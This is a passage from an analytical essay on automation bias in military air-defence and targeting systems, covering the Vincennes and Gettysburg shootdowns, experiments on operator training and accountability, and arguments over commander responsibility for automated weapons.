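On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner seven minutes later. The captain, Will Rogers, took about three minutes and forty seconds to decide after he first heard of a possible threat, according to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

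His crew gave him two pieces of wrong information in that time. One operator announced an F-14 after his IFF query returned a military code that Iranian F-14s were using. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had pointed the query at the airfield, and it did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a different aircraft. Later another operator reported that the contact was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

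Sources differ on what Aegis showed the crew. Kahn and colleagues write that it identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The official inquiry supports only the claim that it showed the aircraft climbing. In an endorsement printed with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Identification was the crew's job, so they went against correct altitude data but had no correct identification from Aegis to overrule.

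This is roughly the reverse of the Tornado case, where a crew accepted a wrong label from the computer. But the altitude mistake may have had a cause other than simple disbelief. Ding describes evidence that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would have got the American aircraft's altitude. Alternatively, a sailor may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude. The investigators never resolved the matter.

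Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, suspected stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data". Practice under pressure might cure those problems, but more theory about Aegis would not. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, had complained that Aegis's operational tests lacked such stress training. The F-14 mistake instead involved a small piece of knowledge about how the equipment works. An operator who had it firmly in mind that his query stayed pointed at the airfield could have moved it and asked again.

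The Chairman thought that neither mistake decided the outcome, since the captain would have had to treat an unidentified contact as hostile anyway. This conclusion is plausible, but it also suits the Navy. He accepted that a captain in battle must rely on his subordinates because he cannot double-check every report, which is a strong reason to train them well.

No one was punished. The regional commander had given one officer an administrative censure, a private letter meant to teach rather than punish, but the Chairman recommended against it and the Defense Secretary said it should be withdrawn.

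### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. The cruiser fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. Its crew had identified the first aircraft as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The two airmen in that aircraft ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second aircraft passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

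Kahn and colleagues had published their account of the Navy's preference for human judgement a month before. Yet Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that the investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. A crew can evidently rely too much on automation even in a service that generally prefers human judgement.

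The ship's technology had been failing for weeks. Its IFF worked only intermittently, and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Many of the crew knew that the IFF often failed, but the sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know it was out at that moment, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. When the jets did not show up as friendly, the watch had no particular reason to blame the equipment. They would have learned of the outage from a decent handover by the previous watch, but not from a course on how IFF works.

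The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), first lists a lack of integrated training between the Gettysburg and the rest of the group. It then lists a lack of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. In Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an official from the group complains that their two-day joint exercise was too short to try something, see it fail and try again.

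The ship's crew had taken no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The captain was surprised to learn that some of the jets had switched to defending the group, and people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. In the almost five minutes after the first missile hit, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to stop firing. The crew needed to practise with the people around them and to be told the plan. Most of these problems had little to do with how well anyone understood Aegis.

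The Navy has since started fifteen training initiatives and spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis software. An officer told reporters that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but said that people at several levels could have prevented it. Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says that he was "relieved", which can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover. The Navy blacked out all punishments in the published report, and a senior officer said only that it had taken action "across all the operators involved", so outsiders can't tell whether any sailor was punished for not knowing that the IFF had failed. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had not properly assessed the risk that had built up in the group.

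### Whether the software was to blame

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks explanations that focus on the crew start too late, because officials and contractors settle most of what makes military software safe or dangerous years before a crew sees it. They usually follow a "waterfall" process, in which they set the requirements first, then build the system, and let operators try it near the end. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays and leaves faults undiscovered. When operators do find a fault, it is often too late or too expensive to fix.

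His best evidence concerns the Vincennes. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with earlier systems and recalls screaming at his boss about it. He lost the argument, so crews had to compare successive altitudes in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator while fighting. After the shootdown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended looking into such an indicator. The Navy's 153-page report mentions Captain Rogers more than seventy times but never mentions RCA.

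Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe in exercises before the war, and in a 2005 review the Defense Science Board could not work out why nobody had made a serious effort to fix the problem. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to override the computer.

He is persuasive about the Vincennes. An arrow on the screen would have helped every crew on every Aegis ship, including frightened ones, and it is hard to think of a training course that could do as much. But he understates how much training matters in the Patriot case.

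Developers left uncorrected a fault that caused the system to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the operators' course didn't cover it either. The Army knew enough in 2003 to write a lesson on the fault, which would have taken minutes to teach, though it might not have saved the Tornado.

Ding's example from the 1991 Gulf War supports the same conclusion. A Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a patch but did not rush it out, because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better development would have removed the fault, but a clear instruction to restart the computer regularly would also have helped until the patch arrived. Slow procurement makes it more important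 to tell operators about known faults, because they have to work with them for longer.

Ding also cites a success, the US Air Force's use of software from its Kessel Run unit to plan flights out of Kabul in 2021. The unit develops its tools with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights strained the system, engineers fixed it within twelve hours. But this was planning software on a single 17-day mission, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would prevent a shootdown. The faulty IFF software in the Gettysburg shootdown, which came after Ding's article, fits his theory well, but the missing handover and the seven days with the group do not.

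### From written rules to machine learning

The Patriot and Aegis software in these accidents followed rules written by programmers, but Ding argues that the lessons still apply to machine learning because AI is also software, and armed forces buy it in the same way. He is surely right about the human side of the problem. Watching a reliable machine is dull however it is programmed, data links will still fail, and a crew that has never practised with neighbouring units will misunderstand them.

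Lessons about particular faults carry over less well to learned systems. Patriot's testers could describe what they found in a sentence that any operator would understand. The faults of a learned system may depend on combinations of conditions that nobody can describe, and then an instructor can only show trainees examples of its mistakes and hope they develop an intuition for them. This is a difference of degree, because the false missile tracks that Patriot radars could produce when working close together were also hard to foresee, even though people had written every rule in the software.

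The same false-alarm calculation applies to learned systems, but their error rate is less certain. If a system that misclassified 0.1 per cent of friendly flights in testing misclassifies 1 per cent in an unfamiliar area, the 41 false alarms become 410, and 98 per cent of all alarms are false. An operator who memorised the old figure would trust the system far too much. Someone has to count the errors in the field and give crews the new figure.

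The more frequent updates Ding proposes would also make operators' training go out of date sooner, so crews would have to repeat Hawley's hard cases after each significant update.

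## What experiments show about understanding a system and using it well

Saying that an operator "understands" a system can mean that he knows humans in general trust machines too much, that he knows how his own system fails (for instance, that it sometimes mistakes aircraft for anti-radiation missiles), or that he has practised with its failures until he can spot them. Psychologists have run experiments on these kinds of understanding since the 1990s, mostly with students at desktop simulators, and the evidence is strongest for practice with failures.

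Much less evidence comes from the military. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population, and its subjects were cadets, not operators.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. After most answers, they received a recommendation labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then keep or change their answer. The researchers also told them whether this adviser had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

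Kahn and colleagues used a comparison group of 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries.

| Share of answers changed after a recommendation | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an adviser with extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
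| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. This ratio is more reliable than the exact rates. The paper's summary statistics give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, which differ from the rates it reports elsewhere for what looks like the same measure, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

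The cadets also took far more notice of how much the adviser had been tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the well-tested adviser and the less-tested one. The cadets' habit is sensible and close to what is recommended in measure G of the Political Declaration, but it could not help them here because both advisers were wrong equally often.

The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer. In the rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and civilians 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

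Kahn and colleagues found similar algorithm aversion in both groups, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice.

That inference may rest on a miscount. According to the paper, the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so only about 524 easy rounds would have had AI advice of any kind. The paper's total is 516, which seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. About 258 of the 516 recommendations would have been correct, and the paper counts 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as rejected. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected so many. More likely, many already had the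 right answer and had nothing to change.

### Why the cadets' results cannot be credited to training

The study did not randomly assign people to West Point or civilian life, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. West Point selects its students. Among the cadets, 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent studied science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey, which earned a tiny amount of course credit, so those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

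The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so it seems harsh to call him biased for it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is a rough guide to how sure a person feels.

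One result in the paper casts some doubt on the idea that AI education made the difference. The cadets scored much higher on an index of AI knowledge, experience and familiarity, but once the analysis controlled for group, a higher score did not predict fewer errors. If learning about AI protected people from errors, the better-informed members of each group should have made fewer of them. The cadets' advantage might come from military training in making decisions, from selection, or from something nobody measured. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

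The civilian sample came from a nine-country survey of 9,000 people, and Horowitz and Kahn published their analysis of that survey in 2024. According to the later paper, they found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. People with a little background in AI relied on it too much, while those with more were better at judging it.

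Nobody in the survey took a course, so this result doesn't show that short courses do harm. Knowledge also made up only a fifth of the index, and the rest was experience of AI and familiarity with it. The two quiz questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both correctly. "A little knowledge" therefore mostly means having used some AI products and heard about others. An operator who has learned that his radar produces false tracks when another radar is nearby may also know only a little, but that knowledge is much more useful.

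### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

One medical trial tested professionals who had taken a real course. Akhtar (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered the trial, in which every doctor would first learn what large language models, the software behind chatbots, can do, how to write requests for them and how to evaluate their answers. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

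According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with twenty hours of such training diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions for half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, reports average scores of 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice and 84.9 per cent with the sound advice. He calls this a drop of 14 percentage points, although the figures differ by 11.6; the larger number may come from a statistical adjustment. He says the errors affected three of the six cases.

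The physicians in the trial had twenty hours of general instruction in addition to a medical degree, yet those given bad advice did worse than those given good advice. Part of that gap may reflect how much the good advice helped, since the trial had no group that worked without advice. Patel concludes that education can't solve automation bias, but the trial can't support that because every participant had the training. Untrained physicians might have done far worse. A force that gives its analysts a similar course should still expect some of them to accept wrong targets.

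### Teaching people about the bias itself

A simpler approach is to tell operators that people over-rely on machines and hope that they watch themselves. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of whom are serving American officers with flying backgrounds, recommend this for the armed forces in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*. They argue from road-safety research that people correct their behaviour once they realise what they are doing.

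*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested almost exactly this. Students in her simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

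In a study of 80 students, those with an aid that announced events and gave instructions responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with about 84 for those without it. But when the aid failed to announce six events, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions, though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

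These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was really 94 per cent, but they still followed its instructions. An instructor who asks operators after a lesson how far they trust a system may learn very little about how they will use it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, Skitka varied what the students were told about checking the aid. Students told only that they could check it followed an average of 3.84 of its six false instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31. Another group, who were also told that they must check it but were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes, followed 2.59. Only this group did significantly better than the others.

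Explaining the bias therefore helped, and took a few minutes. But those students still followed more than four in ten of the false instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen made no difference. Neither did adding a second crew member, so a second person in a cabin may not catch what the first misses. The pairs were students new to the task, though, and a trained crew with practised roles might do better.

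### Meeting failures in practice

Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared a warning with experience. Students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Before using the aid, they spent a session of several hours learning to find and manage faults by hand.

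Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students to use a diagnostic aid and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. The groups were small, so these figures represent about eight people in ten and two in eleven. When the aid later missed another fault, 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the other group missed it. The warned students had improved only after experiencing a real failure.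 If an air-defence crew learns in the same way, that failure might be shooting down an aircraft.

At the end of the test, the aid named the wrong fault, and about three-quarters of the students in each group accepted its diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch for missed alarms but had not improved how they handled false diagnoses. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

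A battery crew that has practised only with false missile tracks may therefore be no better at noticing a real missile that the computer has missed. Instructors would have to include every main kind of failure in their courses, but for a system built with machine learning they may not know them all.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger version with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed five or twenty faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted this final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

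Students who saw the aid fail early went on to check 97 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent in the other group, without taking detectably longer. Their stated trust in the aid fell sharply and then recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. The experiment tracked this effect for only about two hours, so it does not show whether a planted failure would still make an operator careful six months later.

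It also showed why an order to check is not enough. Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly recall the readings. Three of them remembered a normal gas flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on the screen was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

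So an operator can complete every step of a verification drill and still miss the error. The read-aloud drill that The Cove proposed would prove that the operator and commander had both looked at the numbers, but not that either had thought about them. Investigators who find a full record of checks in the log may therefore be wrong to conclude that the operator knowingly ignored the evidence.

The Berlin group also compared designs in an experiment with 56 students. Some had an aid that only named the fault, some had one that also recommended actions, and some had one that carried out the repair once they approved it. Up to half of the students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis, whichever version they had. But in a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues cite, wrong advice about ice on the aircraft did more harm when the aid told the pilots what to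 do than when it only told them where the ice was. Leaving the choice of action to the operator may therefore help in some tasks, but it is not a dependable substitute for training.

### Which kind of understanding the evidence supports

In these experiments, practice with a system's failures reduced errors most. People who received Skitka's explanation of automation bias followed about a third fewer false instructions than people given ordinary training, but missed as many events. In Berlin, experiencing a failure during practice cut the corresponding errors by more than three-quarters, even though the researchers in the smaller experiment had warned everyone in the comparison group that the aid might fail. The tasks differed, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable, but only a large correction would reverse their order.

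*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is less contradictory than it looks, because training reduced the bias but did not remove it. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still made an error by following it. The review also says that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which fits the Berlin results if simple practice means hours with a machine that works. Such practice may even make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

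These experiments barely test the kind of understanding that advocates of operator training talk about most, which is knowing how and why a particular system fails. None of them compared a group taught the aid's known faults with a group that spent the same hours on ordinary practice. The Berlin students learned that the aid could fail, but not when or why. An army that wants to know whether its operators need this knowledge would have to run that comparison itself.

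There is indirect evidence that people need knowledge to check a system's output. The Berlin students could catch a false diagnosis only because they had learned to diagnose faults by hand. Looking at a gas flow doesn't help someone who cannot read it. Likewise, a radar operator needs to know how an anti-radiation missile normally flies before he can doubt the computer's label. Such knowledge makes checking possible, and practice with failures seems to get people to do it. But this knowledge is mostly about what the system monitors, such as missiles and aircraft, and much less about how the software works.

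Hardly any of these studies show whether training makes people reject good advice. The Berlin and NASA training experiments counted the wrong advice people accepted but not the correct advice they refused, and the West Point figures on refusal are doubtful. Suppose 950 of a decision-support system's 1,000 recommendations are right. If the 2012 result carried over, practice with failures would cut the wrong recommendations operators accept from about ten to about two. But if the same practice led them to reject one more in every hundred correct recommendations, it would add nine or ten new errors and cancel the gain.

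Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on the consequences of the errors. Rejecting a correct warning of an incoming missile can kill the crew, while rejecting a correct recommendation to bomb a depot usually leaves the depot standing until somebody looks again. Forces should probably mix correct and faulty recommendations in their exercises in roughly the proportions operators will meet, and mark trainees down both for rejecting correct ones and for accepting faulty ones. Medical schools have begun to try similar formats. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot.

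All of this assumes that the operator has time to check, as the students in the spacecraft simulator did, but a battery crew facing a ballistic missile often does not.

### Making people answer for their decisions

An operator who must answer for his mistakes seems likely to check more carefully. If he does, accountability would prevent wrongful attacks as well as settle who answers for them afterwards. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, finds surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation. Most earlier studies looked at people dealing with one another.

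The best-known experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, is among those Wilkins lists as finding better performance. Participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. This suggests that what people must answer for matters. For example, a crew that expects to be questioned only about its speed has little reason to spend three seconds checking again.

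*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a task closer to the military one. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat scene with the help of an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. The accountable students apparently stopped relying on the aid when it was unreliable.

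Results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computerised displays, complete simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers afterwards compared pilots by whether they said they felt accountable for how they used the automation, those who did had checked it more and made fewer errors.

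That does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments, because nobody assigned them to feel accountable. A careful pilot may both feel responsible and check his instruments because he is careful. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar link between feeling accountable and using automation well in two samples, but the research group was largely the same, so this is not clearly independent support. The null result may have occurred because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, and an experimenter can add little to that. The same would be true of most soldiers.

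Accountability can also push people towards the wrong decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who expect to be judged may choose what they think the judge would prefer. They write about business managers, but operators face the same risk. If an operator overrules the computer and a missile hits the airfield, an inquiry will ask why he thought he knew better. If he follows it and the target turns out to be an airliner, he can say that he did what the system recommended. An operator who reasons this way will rely on the computer more as his fear of an inquiry grows.

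Accountability in these experiments is also very mild. A student who has to explain a bad score to a researcher risks only brief embarrassment, so the experiments don't measure the effect of a possible prison sentence. They provide modest support for telling operators beforehand that they will have to explain how they checked a recommendation, but no evidence that heavier penalties would make them check better.

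Pressure on operators also won't help where the service has told them to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures may instruct personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting error would look like automation bias from outside, but the cause would be a decision by senior officers, whose orders the operator was following.

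## Accountability that rests on the commander

The *commander model* makes the commander answer for every use of a system, whether or not he was watching. This seems natural when senior officers have told crews to trust the machine. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a Canadian policy brief, notes that militaries already often say that responsibility ultimately rests with whoever holds command authority, whether a machine, a person or a mixed team carried out the order.

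Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, explains the reasoning with the example of a ship's captain. If her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, the US Navy relieves her of command, because she was responsible for the ship even when she was not on the bridge. Filler adds that leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than for every failure.

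A commander who hands a task to a machine still answers for it, as a captain does when he hands the bridge to a watch officer. Filler thinks more complex systems give commanders more to do, since they must state their intentions more exactly and learn the limits of their tools. When events move too fast for people to react, the commander has to exercise judgement earlier, when he decides whether to authorise the system and what limits to set. So if the air-defence battery's commander permits automatic mode, he answers for every missile the battery launches within those limits.

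### Losing a command and being guilty of a crime

A captain can lose command of her ship without being accused of a crime. Writers on autonomous weapons often treat loss of command and criminal liability as the same kind of accountability.

*Military accountability* is broader than *command responsibility*. West cites the law scholar James Kraska for the view that a commander is responsible for everything about a unit, including its training, organisation, direction and discipline. On this view, the commander answers directly for every weapon and tactic the unit uses, and the use of AI does not change that. Command responsibility is a doctrine of criminal law that makes commanders liable for certain crimes by their subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander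 in the Philippines.

| | Military accountability | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander answers for | Everything the unit does or fails to do | War crimes by subordinates |
| What others must show | That he ran the unit badly | All the conditions of the crime |
| Who decides | His superiors, civilian leaders or military justice | A criminal court |
| What he may suffer | Loss of his post, or military discipline | A conviction |

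Suppose an analyst who runs a decision-support system deliberately enters ambulances as military vehicles, and the unit strikes three of them. To convict his commander under the doctrine, a prosecutor has to prove four things.

The analyst must have been the commander's subordinate. An engineer at the company that wrote the software normally is not one, and neither is an analyst in an ally's headquarters.

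For the commander to be liable, the analyst must also have committed a crime. He did, because he knew the vehicles were ambulances. If he had honestly mistaken them for army trucks, there would probably be no war crime, since war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. For the same reason, commanders are not criminally liable for most accidents with automated air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed the computer's label, so they committed no crime for which their commander could be liable, even if his superiors had good reason to ask how he had prepared them.

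Third, the commander must have known about the crime or had reason to know. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, stresses that commanders have a duty to look for reasonably available information and cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If video of the first strike clearly showed an ambulance and the commander never asked to see the video, he probably had reason to know. The doctrine is stricter than most criminal law because he need not have wanted ambulances hit.

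Finally, the commander must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crime or punish it. These measures don't have to work. If he suspends the analyst after the first strike, stops further attacks from the analyst's list and calls in investigators, he has probably done enough, even if another unit has already launched the second strike.

Miller points out that the doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilians who lead the armed forces. If the battalion commander also saw the video and did nothing, he may be liable too.

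### West's argument that existing law leaves no gap

Critics of autonomous weapons say these conditions will be too hard to prove, because so many people help build and run such a weapon that investigators may never find the one at fault, and because nobody may have known what it would do. West replies that many people also help build a conventional missile, and that civilian deaths in war are often not crimes. For her, the relevant question is whether AI makes it harder than it is now to hold commanders and states liable.

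She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon works, and whether he authorised it for its intended use and within the law. She would also ask whether he met his obligations if it malfunctioned or behaved unpredictably, or if a subordinate misused it. If he failed on any of these points and a war crime followed, she says, he is liable. If he did everything right, an investigation can still turn to the manufacturer, the testers, the people who maintain the weapon and the operator.

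West's questions are good, but a commander can fail one without being a criminal. An officer who never learned how his weapon works is bad at his job. To convict him of a war crime, a court would usually also want evidence that he intended the unlawful attack or recklessly ignored the danger of one. The questions are therefore more useful for establishing military accountability than criminal guilt.

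West thinks the real shortage will be of commanders willing to rely on systems they must answer for. History offers some support for this. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small American weapon that could search an area for targets by itself. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that it would attack the wrong things, especially over large areas or long periods. These leaders were senior officials rather than unit commanders, but their caution is what West would predict.

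To overcome this reluctance, West says, commanders need predictability, training and discipline.

Predictability, for West, means that the commander can anticipate both what the system will do and how his unit will use it. Testing a machine-learning system and limiting where and how long it operates can reduce the uncertainty. West also discusses law scholar Peter Margulies's idea of "dynamic diligence", under which the unit keeps monitoring and testing the system and can shut it down at any time. Before relying on AI for targeting, the commander should know how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system tells civilians from combatants, how often its data are updated, and whether it holds fire in cases of doubt.

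Soldiers should first learn the system individually, then use it with a small unit under stress, and finally take part in large exercises that resemble the battlefield. West wants every stage to cover automation bias and the law of war. Patriot crews before 2003, who could qualify by completing drills, would have fallen well short of her standard.

For West, discipline includes a willingness to accept losses rather than use a weapon unlawfully. Soldiers should refuse unlawful orders, and step in if a colleague's use of the system may lead to a war crime. But operators can only step in if they recognise the misuse, so a commander who relies on their discipline also needs them to be trained to tell lawful uses of automatic mode from unlawful ones.

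### Writing the commander's decision down

If a commander makes most of his judgements before a system starts operating, investigators need to know what he decided. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which a commander records what an autonomous system may do when people cannot intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records which treatments she would refuse if she could no longer decide for herself.

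The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation and operations. Together they run the system through many simulated scenarios at a speed that people can follow. They slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, and speed it up for an undersea drone that may do nothing for days. The directive describes the system and the conditions it suits, the missions and limits that the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and the risks the commander is willing to take. It separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. It also covers safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and the records that the system must keep for later review.

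A directive for the air-defence battery might permit automatic mode only against ballistic missiles and only in a sector without airliner routes, and require the crew to leave that mode if they lose the civilian flight feed. Devitt's outline allows for such duties, since it can include what subordinates near the system must watch for and when they should intervene. An operator would then know in advance what he is supposed to stop.

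The exercise might have saved the F/A-18 pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003. One slow rehearsal of the improvised standby procedure would probably have shown that, in automatic mode, "ready" meant the system would fire.

Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives have not improved the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change and no conversation can cover every possibility. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that its makers can restrict what it does. This solves only part of the problem, because a battery can follow its directive perfectly while an airliner flies where none was expected when the directive was written.

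Devitt says the commander who signs must know the system intimately, while more senior commanders need a summary but still accept ultimate responsibility. She makes an exception when someone with an agenda gives the signing commander only part of the facts. She thinks this commander lacks the freedom of choice that moral responsibility requires. He would still have to explain his decision, but much of the blame would move to whoever withheld the facts.

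Deveraux would put the commander's decision into general policy rather than a document for each system. He complains that the American directive on autonomy uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before using a weapon. In his view, people argue too much about whether a human can intervene in the last seconds of a strike. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement, under four headings:

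- **Certification.** Operators earn a formal qualification through classes and graded simulated missions, and the staff who plan attacks also train on the system.
- **Authority.** Policy says which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a battalion the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** The staff complete a checklist covering flight paths, areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may run without human contact.
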